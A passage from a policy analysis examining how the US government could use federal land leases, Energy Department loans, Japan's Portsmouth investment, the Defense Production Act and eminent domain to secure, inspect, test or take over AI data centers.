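The most common complaint is about money. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office for fiscal year 2027, and both chambers rejected the request. Wilkinson reports that a draft from the Senate's appropriations committee would allow about $467.8 million for the mission across three offices. For now, the department is spending at 2026 levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11. In July, Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in commitments from federal agencies, but some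 of that is presumably money they already had.

Critics also say the administration's research goals are hard to reconcile with its cuts to science agencies, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff of the White House science office under Biden, told Tech Policy Press that the mission should be part of a larger research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work. In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. He agrees that funding limits what the mission can do, and he wants Congress to provide more and to write the mission into law. A law would protect the mission from the next president, who could otherwise revoke Trump's order, as Trump did with Biden's.

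Tight budgets make the companies more important. They have promised $2.5 billion, about five times the Senate committee's figure, although a company can value its tokens at list price even if producing them costs much less. A department that relies on donated computing will find it harder to insist on strict terms with the donors.

Another worry is that companies will turn public data into private products. A company could use the results of taxpayer-funded experiments to improve a model, keep the improvement secret for five years, and then charge the laboratories to use it. The department can answer that the government gets a free license, that the company may not use the data for anything else, and that Option B or the laboratory's deployment license is available if a company asks for too much. It can add that companies lead only 19 of the 278 projects it selected in July, while universities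 lead 168. This is a decent answer for small projects but a less convincing one for a frontier developer, because the government's license may be useless without the developer's original model.

The Institute for Law & AI sees the mission as a chance to modernize oversight of research that people could misuse, because AI and automated laboratories speed up dangerous work as well as safe work. The red-teaming clause helps, but it lets the project's members decide whether their own model is dangerous enough to need red-teaming.

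The companies' commitments are also vague, and the department has said little in response to that concern. Trump's order requires a yearly report to the president on the scope and results of the partnerships. If the department published that report and included how much computing each company had delivered, Congress could see how much of the $2.5 billion had materialized before deciding how much to add.

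## What leverage do rents, loans and investment deals add?

A landlord's main threat is eviction, which officials would rarely use because it is so drastic. A lender or investor that pays in stages can hold back the next payment until the company fixes a problem, and can do so on private land too. The government has made little use of this leverage in the data center projects so far. The largest sum it directs, $33.3 billion of Japanese money at Portsmouth, is for gas plants and has no public conditions about AI. Most companies probably come to a federal site for faster power. At a site like Paducah, getting power a year sooner might be worth about $5.6 billion per gigawatt, which limits what the government can ask for in return.

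### Rent, in cash or in computing

At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy asked bidders to propose a payment for each of three periods (development, construction and initial operation) and to justify it with market prices for similar land. This "return to the government" was one of the two most heavily weighted factors in choosing a winner. The payment also had to address the department's objectives for the site, which included secure AI computing and support for its own research. A bidder could therefore argue that an offer of computing time deserved a high score on this factor, which counted much more than the security plan.

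Cash rent gives the department very little influence. It is tiny compared with the cost of a data center, and under the Atomic Energy Act it probably goes to the Treasury rather than to the department.

Payment in kind is more promising. The department said it might consider shared infrastructure or "co-location services," if it had the legal authority to accept them. In co-location, a customer puts its own computers in a building whose operator supplies the power and cooling. The department would own its computers and decide what ran on them, whereas a tenant that paid in computing time would keep control of the machines. A small hall of government computers could therefore give the department more control than a larger amount of computing time, although the department would have to buy the chips.

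Because the project had to be viable without the department's business, the department can't get much by threatening to take that business elsewhere.

At Portsmouth, neither side appears to have published the rent. The Department of Energy has described only one payment in the land agreement that benefits the government, SB Energy's promise to fund faster cleanup. That may save the government a lot of money, but it gives officials no say over the computers.

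### Energy Department loans

The Department of Energy's Loan Programs Office lends to large energy projects, usually those that need $1 billion or more. The department told Oak Ridge bidders that a loan can cover up to 80 percent of a project's eligible costs and run for up to 30 years. One of the office's programs covers projects that replace or repurpose closed energy facilities, expand working ones, or supply electricity that the grid needs to stay reliable. A company must get a conditional commitment under that program by September 30, 2028.

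A lender has influence through covenants, the promises a borrower makes beyond repaying the money. Borrowers commonly agree to report regularly, let the lender inspect the project, and ask permission before selling it or taking on more debt. If the borrower breaks a covenant, the lender can usually stop paying out the loan or demand early repayment. A lender can therefore respond to a small breach with a small penalty, which is difficult for a landlord whose main remedy is to end the lease.

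The loan office can set conditions when it negotiates the main terms, makes a conditional commitment, and signs the final documents, and it can attach more conditions to each payment. It then monitors the project for the life of the loan. For the K-25 tract at Oak Ridge, the department was willing to sign a lease that depended on the loan going through, so it could have negotiated both together.

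A loan covenant on cybersecurity would be easy to justify, because a hacked power plant may not earn enough to repay its loan. A covenant requiring tests of AI models would be much harder to connect to repayment.

These loans also pay for energy projects, so the borrower would often be a power company rather than the AI developer. The department could require the power company to put security terms in its contract with the data center, but the site developer would then have to pass them on to the AI developer. If the loan allowed early repayment, a borrower that disliked the covenants could also end them by refinancing with a bank.

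### Why a company may have to choose between benefits

Congress has barred the loan office from guaranteeing loans to projects expected to depend on certain other federal support, including grants, federal purchases and leases of federal land. This "denial of double benefit" rule is meant to prevent a borrower from repaying one federal agency with money from another. Congress exempted leases at full market value that are paid entirely in cash to the Treasury.

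Computing time is an awkward way to pay rent because a project that paid in kind, or got below-market rent under the Hall Amendment, would fall outside the exception. The table shows how the rule, as the Department of Energy explained it to bidders, would apply to some possible deals.

| Other federal support | Could the project still get a loan? |
|---|---|
| Federal land at market rent, all in cash | Yes |
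| Federal land at a discount | Probably not |
| Federal land, with part of the rent paid in computing | Probably not |
| Federal tax benefits | Yes |
| A federal grant for the same work | Probably not |
| A federal computing contract that the project needs to repay the loan | Probably not |
| An ordinary federal purchase of computing at market price | Probably |

Developers may be able to avoid the problem by splitting the project. The department said that support for a fully separate part of a project might not trigger the rule, so a power company could perhaps take the loan while the data center's developer paid its rent in computing. But the department decides each case on its facts, and it may not consider a power plant built mainly for one data center fully separate.

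The same rule limits the financial support that Trump's Executive Order 14318 directs the Commerce Department to organize. A company that accepted a grant might be unable to get an Energy Department loan for the same project. The order is also subject to available appropriations, so Commerce needs money from Congress or existing programs.

Commerce could use this support to get security promises from companies building data centers on private land. But the order gives agencies a reason to ask for little, because aid can escape environmental review when the agency lacks substantial control over how the aid is used. Opponents of a project could cite detailed conditions on the data center as evidence that the agency has that control. A security standard probably wouldn't prove control by itself, but an agency in a hurry may not want to test that in court.

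### Japan's money at Portsmouth

The government has much more formal power over the money for the Portsmouth gas plants. In 2025, Japan agreed to invest $550 billion in the United States as part of a tariff deal. The two governments set out the terms in a *Memorandum of Understanding* signed on September 4.

A committee chaired by the US commerce secretary recommends projects to the president after consulting a second committee with members from the United States and Japan. The president selects the projects and can make investments until January 19, 2029, the day before his term ends. Japan then has at least 45 business days to provide the money. Japan may refuse, but it would lose part of its share of the income until the United States had made up the missing amount, and the president could raise tariffs on Japanese goods.

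Each investment goes through its own legal vehicle, which the United States or someone it appoints runs as general partner, the partner in charge of the business. Once the project has cash to distribute, the vehicle pays it out in two steps:

1. The two countries split the cash equally until each has received a set amount. That amount is enough to repay Japan's investment in installments over 20 years or the life of the project, whichever is shorter, with interest.
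2. The United States gets 90 percent of anything left, and Japan gets 10 percent.

The 90 percent share may not apply for years at Portsmouth. Suppose Japan provides the full $33.3 billion, the plants last at least 20 years, and the interest rate is 5 percent. In the first full year, the set amount for each country would be about $3.3 billion, split evenly between principal and interest. The plants would need to produce $6.7 billion of spare cash before the 90 percent share applied. Even if all 9.2 GW ran constantly, they would have to earn about $83 per megawatt-hour after fuel and other costs, which is a lot for gas plants. Any shortfall carries over to later years. Until then, the United States would still collect half the cash without having provided the capital.

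Most of the Japanese money hasn't arrived. The Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), a state-owned lender, signed its first loan for the project on April 17, 2026. Including money from private banks, the loan totals about $1.885 billion, or 6 percent of the planned amount, according to JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026). Further loans for Portsmouth and two other projects will depend on progress, according to *JBIC, Commercial Banks to Lend 2.2 B. Dollars for U.S. Investment*.

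The Japanese lenders can therefore slow the gas plants by withholding later loans. JBIC also approved the funding on the condition that it would review the environmental effects afterward, because the documents weren't ready. JBIC's *Interim Environmental Examination Report* (2026) describes a site of about 2,000 acres of private land and parcels in and near the old uranium plant, where the turbines' exact positions were still undecided.

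### Does the Japanese money reach the data center?

The investment covers power plants and related transmission lines, not the data center. SB Energy expects no federal financing for the data center complex, according to the Federal Permitting Dashboard's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*.

The government might still be able to use the electricity as leverage. As general partner, it could push for a power contract that requires the data center to meet a security standard. Such a contract could cover all 17 planned buildings, while the Energy Department's lease would cover only the two on federal land. This would give the government its widest reach at Portsmouth, but there is no public sign that anyone has tried it. It might not work, because the plants will connect to the local grid, and a regulated utility normally has to serve similar customers on the same published terms. It is also unclear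 how much of the plants the federal vehicle will own.

The deal may even weaken the Energy Department's bargaining position as landlord. In the memorandum, the United States said it intended to arrange federal land, water and power for these projects where feasible, help find buyers for their output, and speed up regulatory approvals. The memorandum isn't legally binding, and either country can end it by written notice. But if the Energy Department delayed the campus to get better security terms, the government might have to wait longer for its half of the cash from the gas plants, and the Commerce Department would have to explain the delay to Japan.

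Private companies are supporting the data center itself. Nvidia's guarantee covers the first 4.25 GW, with an option to extend it to the other 3.75 GW, according to *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), an announcement by SB Energy's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. Nvidia will also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promised the White House that their data centers would not raise household electricity costs, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. Trump announced the promise in a proclamation, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Federal Register, 2026).

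The companies agreed to build, bring or buy the new power they need and to pay for the lines and equipment that deliver it. They also agreed to negotiate separate electricity rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates whether or not they use the power. A utility can spend years recovering the cost of a power plant. Without this commitment, other customers could have to pay the remaining cost if an AI company left after five years.

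The government can't enforce the pledge directly. Inside Climate News points out that it is voluntary, unlike a statute or regulation, although Trump had called it "mandatory." The proclamation has no penalties, deadlines or inspections, and it leaves the companies to negotiate their rates "voluntarily." Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes the approach as industry self-commitment instead of new legal mandates.

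State regulators and utilities can make parts of the pledge binding. Once a regulator approves a special rate for data centers, the customer has to pay it, whatever happens to the pledge. The Department of Energy could also write the promises into a ground lease. The department says the Portsmouth project complies with the pledge, although SB Energy was not one of the seven signers. OpenAI was, but the department's explanation relies mainly on commitments by SB Energy and the utility AEP Ohio. In March, the department still described the special rate as something the two companies "will agree to."

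The pledge also applies to the signers' data centers on private land, so it covers far more of the industry than any lease could. The White House got those promises without offering land or money in return, probably because companies also wanted to calm public anger about electricity bills. The pledge includes nothing about security or testing. Similar promises about protecting model weights may be harder to get, since poor security doesn't raise voters' monthly bills.

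### An illustration: how much is a year worth?

This example estimates the largest burden a company would accept to get power sooner. It uses Paducah's published cost and size, but the other numbers are assumptions.

The Paducah project, including its power plant, should cost about $100 billion for 1.8 GW, or $56 billion per gigawatt. Suppose investors want a return of 10 percent a year. If the company has spent all the money and then has to wait a year for power, the delay costs it $10 billion, or $5.6 billion per gigawatt.

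A company that could get power a year sooner on federal land than at the private site would therefore accept conditions costing it up to $5.6 billion per gigawatt. The third column gives this limit as a yearly cost over a 20-year lease, also at 10 percent.

| Time saved on federal land | Limit per GW | Limit per GW, per year | Limit for a 1.8 GW campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $11.1 billion | $1.3 billion | $20 billion |
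| 1 year | $5.6 billion | $650 million | $10 billion |
| 6 months | $2.8 billion | $330 million | $5 billion |
| 3 months | $1.4 billion | $160 million | $2.5 billion |
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the department wanted security measures that cost $100 million per gigawatt a year, a company would accept them even if federal land saved it only three months. A rule that idled the cluster would be much more expensive. A full year of idling would cost $5.6 billion per gigawatt, so about six weeks of idle time every year would cancel out the benefit of getting power a year sooner.

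Slow negotiations also reduce the benefit. If federal land saves a year but negotiating the conditions takes four extra months, the company saves only eight months, and its limit falls to $3.7 billion per gigawatt.

Cheap loans would add much less leverage than getting power sooner. If the Energy Department lent 80 percent of the roughly $7 billion that Paducah's gas plants might cost, at two percentage points below the market rate, the borrower would save about $115 million in the first year. Getting power a year sooner is worth almost $1.2 billion a year to the whole campus, about ten times as much.

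The estimate could be too high, because a company buys many of its chips late in construction and might be able to use them elsewhere during a delay, leaving less than the full $56 billion per gigawatt idle. It could also be too low, because an AI developer could lose customers or its place among the leading companies during a year's delay, and that might matter more than the return on its capital.

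The government would also rarely get the full amount. To do so, it would need several companies competing for the site, none of which could get power as quickly from another landlord. A company can use a competing offer from the Army, or from a state with a good industrial site, to bargain with the Energy Department. Federal agencies could avoid undercutting one another by agreeing on a minimum set of security terms, but private landowners would still compete with them.

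If a private site is equally quick, the limit falls to zero because the company has no reason to make concessions for speed, though it might still accept a few conditions in return for cheap land or less local opposition. The federal projects don't look especially fast so far. Portsmouth won't start operating before 2028, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing*, and Paducah won't be complete until 2031 or 2032. A fair comparison would be with private sites that started at the same time, and those may be slow too.

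SB Energy also has private land beside the federal site at Portsmouth. If both sites can get electricity at the same time, using the federal land saves the company nothing, and it can avoid costly lease conditions by building on the private land instead. The department would have more leverage if it could reserve the old plant's existing power connections for buildings on federal land.

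## Could the government inspect, restrict or take over a cluster?

In a crisis, the government could probably get computing time on a private cluster. It could also take the whole cluster if Congress provided the authority and the money. Examining a training run would be harder. No federal law makes developers submit their models for testing before release, and none clearly lets officials stop a training run because the model might be dangerous. Most existing powers apply equally on private land. A federal lease could add rights to inspect and test, and to reserve computing time, but only if officials negotiate for them.

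In September 2026, Trump said the country already had guardrails to regulate and prosecute AI companies, according to KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that Trump meant the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws, but that experts warned nobody had ever tested these tools on frontier models. The act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for the national defense.

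### Examining a training run

Suppose officials hear that a company is training a model that may be unusually good at breaking into computers. They would want to read the training records, question the engineers and test a checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved partway through training).

A landlord with a right of entry can see that a data center is busy, and could probably use power meter readings to tell training from ordinary use. During a large training run, the chips calculate and pause together, so the power draw can jump up and down within seconds, while the load from a chatbot's users rises and falls over the day. Entry and meter readings don't show what the model can do, so officials would also need the AI developer's own records. The government can demand these as landlord only if the lease includes that right and the site developer has passed the requirement on to the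 AI developer.

The president can use Title VII of the Defense Production Act to gather information from companies, whether or not their data centers are on federal land. Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training, red-team results and model weights, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). His order is no longer in force, but a president could issue a similar one.

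Title VII also allows officials to inspect a company's records and premises, so they could in principle go further than Biden did. The inspection has to serve the act's purposes, such as finding out whether industry can meet the military's needs. The company could refuse entry and demand a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that safety inspectors needed a warrant to search a plumbing and electrical business whose owner had turned them away, although they could get one without evidence of a particular violation. A federal tenant that agreed to inspections in its lease would have given up most of its grounds for demanding a warrant, at least for the building.

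A lease clause would also stay in force if the act lapsed. Most of the act is temporary, and Phillips reported that those parts would expire in December 2026. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that Congress has let them lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. A few sections are permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). They include the section that authorizes the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies, but not the section on inspections.

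Companies have also promised to let outsiders check on them. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it is legally voluntary.

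An outside evaluator working inside the company could see far more of a training run than a landlord could by inspecting the building. But the accord leaves the companies to regulate themselves, so officials may learn only what the companies decide to share. At a federal site, the Energy Department could learn more by requiring the AI developer to send it the evaluator's findings.

SB Energy, Brookfield and Amentum, the three site developers the department has chosen, did not sign the accord. The accord therefore leaves out the companies responsible for the buildings, though this matters little for training records, which the AI developer keeps.

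### Testing a model before release

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, lets developers choose whether to give the government early access to a model (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Officials are to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens might therefore fall outside the process.

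The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, already has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) argues that the June order, though voluntary in form, builds significant institutions for reviewing models. That would make it easier to require testing later, because officials would already have the benchmarks, the staff and some practice. As a landlord, the Energy Department could also require in its leases that any covered model trained on the site go through the June process, instead of having to invent its own test.

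The Defense Production Act is a poor substitute. Title I lets the government require a company to fill its order for a product or service ahead of others. But Commerce Department rules generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, Rozenshtein notes, and a developer could argue that it does not yet supply an unreleased model. Officials might be able to use Title VII to get the results of tests the company had already run, but neither title clearly allows them to delay a release while they run their own tests.

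Federal land could therefore add the most in this case, because a lease clause could make a voluntary test mandatory. Developers that already take part would lose little by agreeing. The clause would matter when a company fell out with the government or wanted to beat a rival to market by a few weeks.

### Getting computing in a crisis

Suppose a cyberattack is shutting down hospitals, and the government wants 10,000 AI chips for a month to find and repair the flaws the attackers are using. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost about $18 million. Officials would first try to buy the computing time from a cloud company.

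If the cloud companies had sold all their capacity, the government could use a priority order under Title I of the Defense Production Act to be served before other customers. Agencies regularly use these orders in defense procurement, including for software and IT services, and Rozenshtein considers the authority well established. The government pays for what it receives, and a permanent section of the act protects a company from liability to customers whose orders it has to delay.

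A priority order works best on a company that already rents out chips. OpenAI mainly sells access to models, so it could argue that raw computing power isn't one of its products. SB Energy rents out capacity, but at Portsmouth it has leased all 17 planned buildings to OpenAI.

The government would then have to rely on the act's broader powers. The president can compel a company to accept a contract and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities," which seems broad enough to cover a data center. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But the power is largely untested. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that governments had barely used it since Korea. A president would probably have a good case for taking over part of a cluster for a month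 during a serious attack, and a weaker one for taking over all of it indefinitely.

Congress may narrow these powers. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a bill that would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, declared disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The bill would hardly matter in the hospital example, since the president could declare an emergency that day, but it would matter more if officials wanted to use the act to win a contract dispute.

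In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms for its Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow the models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Some experts said using the law this way would be unprecedented, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*.

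Rozenshtein thought the answer depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the same model without the contract's limits on use, the act's sweeping language arguably favored the government. A demand that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its safety restrictions looked much more like ordering a new product, and forcing a company to express values it rejects might also violate the First Amendment. He added that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behavior. Anthropic refused anyway. The government had more immediate power as a customer than under the act. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reported that after the refusal, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's tools.

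As a landlord, the government has little to offer in a computing crisis unless it planned ahead. The Oak Ridge terms reserved no computing. The Army can accept computing as rent, but a military lease can commit it to pay at most $500,000 a year, enough to rent fewer than 300 chips for a month.

A standby agreement would be more useful. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines promise to lend planes to the military in an emergency in return for access to its peacetime business. A lease could similarly require a company to provide, for example, 10,000 chips within two days at an agreed price. The AI developer could save a checkpoint, pause its training run and resume a month later without losing its work. The government could sign the same agreement with a company on private land, but it would have to offer something other than the land in return.

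Secret work also requires a suitable building, so officials can't simply move Top Secret data into a commercial hall that houses other companies' equipment. If built, the secure campus that the Army listed as its first choice in November would be ready for that kind of work.

### Stopping a cluster or taking it over

As landlord, the government would stop a cluster by ending the lease. The Energy Department would need a reason its lease allows, while the Army might not need one if it kept its statutory right to revoke the lease. Either way, a tenant that refused to leave could ask a court to delay the eviction, and the machines could keep running in the meantime.

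Cutting the power would be faster, but the most obvious federal law for doing this is meant to prevent electricity shortages. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary issue emergency orders about generating and delivering electricity, but a court would probably reject an order that cut off a data center based on what its models might do.

**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze property and forbid transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The property or transaction must involve a foreign interest. SB Energy meets this requirement because SoftBank, a Japanese company, has an interest in it. In theory, a president could block SB Energy's transactions, which would stop the rent and probably the construction. But a dangerous model made by an American developer is not obviously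 a foreign threat, and blocking a company from an allied country would endanger Japan's other investments.

A freeze would also leave ownership unchanged. The act allows confiscation only in connection with armed hostilities or an attack on the United States, and only from the foreigners involved. Courts may interpret such powers narrowly. Rozenshtein points out that the Supreme Court had recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs because judges doubt that vague wording grants vast authority.

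Longterm Wiki's *US Government Authority Over Commercial AI Infrastructure* is more confident, arguing that the government has considerably more authority over private clusters than most people assume. This is partly because it would have to coordinate with only five or six companies, all of them American and all with government contracts. Those facts make an order easier to deliver, but the government would still need a legal basis for it.

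**Seizure.** In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authorization from Congress. The Defense Production Act then allowed the president to requisition property, but Truman had not relied on that power, and Congress let the power expire in 1953.

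A section of the Selective Service law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. But it covers orders for "articles or materials," and computing is a service, so the president would need a novel argument to apply it to a cluster.

**Eminent domain.** The government can take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. An agency needs authority from Congress and enough money. It can then file a declaration in court, deposit its estimate of the compensation and become the owner at once, while the court works out the final amount. The general statute covers real estate, but chips are movable property, so the agency would want explicit authority to take them too.

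At Paducah's planned cost, the government would have to pay about $56 billion to permanently take a one-gigawatt cluster and its power plant, roughly the Energy Department's annual budget. Taking a cluster temporarily would be cheaper but might still cost more than the normal rent. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for several years, and its civilian customers went elsewhere. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the company some compensation for its lost customers as well as for the use of the plant. An AI developer that had to turn its users away for a year would make the same claim.

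Federal land may lower the price, depending on the lease. The Supreme Court decided two relevant cases on the same day in 1973:

- In *Almota Farmers Elevator v. United States*, the government took over a lease with seven and a half years left. The tenant had put up buildings for storing grain. The Court said the price had to reflect the chance that the landlord would have renewed the lease, because a private buyer would have counted on it.
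- In *United States v. Fuller*, the government took part of a ranch that was worth more because the owners had permits to graze cattle on federal land next door. It did not have to pay for that extra value, since it could have revoked the permits.

A data center tenant with a firm 30-year lease could therefore demand nearly as much compensation as a private landowner. If the Army had kept its right to revoke the lease, it could argue that it owed far less for the years left on it. The chips would cost the government the same in either case.

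Even after paying for a cluster, the government might not get a working AI project. It would own the buildings and machines, but the AI developer's engineers could stay away and its software would be missing. The developer could also have moved its model weights elsewhere before the government filed its case. To get the model, the government would need a legal way to take the weights, and it would have to price them without comparable sales.

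### Leases, laboratories and state ownership

A government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory avoids most of these problems, because the government owns the site before any dispute begins. The government can also replace the contractor without stopping the work, whereas a landlord that evicts a data center tenant is left with an empty building. When a Honeywell subsidiary took over Sandia National Laboratories from a Lockheed Martin subsidiary in 2017, most of the staff stayed on under the new employer.

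Congress went much further with nuclear material. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the new Atomic Energy Commission owned all the fissionable material produced in the country, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could release large amounts of energy through nuclear fission. The government had to compensate anyone else who had some. Only the commission could legally own plants capable of making such material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. It hired companies to run many of its plants. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under license, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel.

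A similar law for AI would make the government the owner of every cluster above a certain size. The table compares that arrangement with the others on each of an owner's six powers.

| Power | Private site | Federal ground lease | Contractor-operated laboratory | State monopoly on the 1946 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what is run | Company decides; government can put defense orders first | Company decides, within the uses the lease permits | Government sets the programs; contractor runs the jobs | Government decides for all large clusters |
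| Decide who may use it | Company, within sanctions and export rules | Government approves subtenants, but probably not cloud customers | Government, except for time promised to partners | Government |
| Inspect it | With consent, a warrant or a Defense Production Act inquiry | Right to enter the building; computer records only if the lease adds them | Full access, including usage records | Full access, plus a need to search for illegal clusters |
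| Set security rules | Mostly the company | Government can tighten the site's plan; AI developer bound only through a flow-down | Government, through the operating contract | Government |
| Reserve capacity | By purchase or priority order | The same, plus any share written into the lease | Already available, except for partners' shares | All of it |
| Stop it or take it back | Eminent domain with compensation; no clear power to halt a run | End the lease for listed reasons; the military may keep a right to revoke | Order a halt or replace the contractor | Order a halt |

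The laboratory has nearly every power in the table, but only over machines the government can afford to buy. The newest machines are a more complicated case because AMD will share the computing power of those it supplies at Oak Ridge.

A government monopoly would be far harder to establish now than it was in 1946. The government had built the nuclear plants itself during the war, so it had few owners to compensate. AI companies will spend more than $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. Congress would also have to set a size limit and keep changing it as chips improved, because clusters below the limit would eventually be able to do what only the largest can do today.

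The nuclear comparison works better for clusters than for models. A large cluster, like an enrichment plant, is expensive, easy to see from the air and dependent on huge amounts of electricity. But a model's weights can fit on a few disks, and a thief can copy them without removing the original. A state monopoly could therefore control where companies train large models but would have much more trouble controlling where the models go.

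### Who wants what

The Institute for Progress proposes that the government offer faster permits and help with power in exchange for much stronger security. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND explained what that security might involve in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 ways to steal model weights and described five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. They thought this level was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

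The RAND work is about security rather than land, but it strengthens the case for a bargain. The government could offer a tenant security help that is hard to buy elsewhere, such as intelligence about attackers and experience in guarding nuclear secrets. The sites on offer do not automatically come with that help. For example, the Oak Ridge tract was beside the laboratory but outside the laboratory's security fence.

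The Trump administration prefers to impose few conditions. Basu sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start." The accord mentions possible "laws or regulations," so the administration has not ruled out stricter rules.

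Free-market proponents of this view distrust official discretion whoever is president. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidize favored industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. Lease conditions could invite the same abuse, because an official who can reject a subtenant for "any justifiable reason," as at Oak Ridge, can favor one AI developer over another. A published security standard that applied to every tenant would reduce that risk.

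In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Pascal argued that the government should build its own computing capacity and models, with its own staff, so that national security doesn't depend on a few contractors. The government would not need a monopoly to do this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the government would end up running the most important AI project in some form, perhaps with the companies as contractors, and he doubted that a startup could protect the technology or should be in charge of it.

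In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson argued against a single project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They feared that one project would concentrate too much power because its leaders would have no rivals to check them. Several developers can expose one another's mistakes, and a government that depends on several of them can't easily use them all for an illegal purpose.

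The February dispute gives some support to this worry. The Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Anthropic could refuse because it owned its model. Under state ownership, nobody outside the government could have refused. But the dispute also shows a problem with private ownership, since it left a company deciding what the military could do with an important technology. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write the rules for military AI so that neither a company nor the Pentagon decides alone. The same approach would work for leases, with Congress specifying what agencies must require from tenants and what they may not demand.

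### Would companies build elsewhere?

The main objection to strict terms on federal land is that companies would build their data centers elsewhere. The Portsmouth project suggests that they could do this easily. SB Energy plans to put 15 of its 17 buildings on private land next to the federal site, and no public lease condition on AI drove it there. The Air Force got no bids at Arnold even though it reserved no computing for the military. Officials can't assume that companies will accept any terms to get federal land.

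But if federal land did provide power a year sooner, a developer could pay for much better security and still be better off. Testing might cost even less. A 30-day wait before release would delay sales, but the cluster wouldn't have to sit idle, because the company could start training its next model.

Building abroad may also become harder for American companies. Hale (2026) reported in *We're going to keep it all in this country* that in November 2026 Trump was looking to ban them from building AI data centers in foreign countries. A ban would remove one way to avoid the lease terms, but companies could still use the easier way, building on private land in Ohio or Texas. Private landowners would gain from the ban as much as the Energy Department would.

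Congress could apply the same AI rules to data centers on all land, federal or not. Companies would then have no reason to avoid federal sites because of those rules, and the government would no longer need leases to impose them.

Strict lease terms would deter the developers that most need checking. A careful developer might accept testing and inspections because it already does most of what they require, while a reckless one might build on private land instead. This seriously weakens the case for using leases to catch dangerous models.

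It matters less for the other goals. A federal site can make one company's model weights safer from theft even if a rival's weights are not protected. In the hospital example, the government would need only one cluster whose owner had agreed to lend it 10,000 chips.
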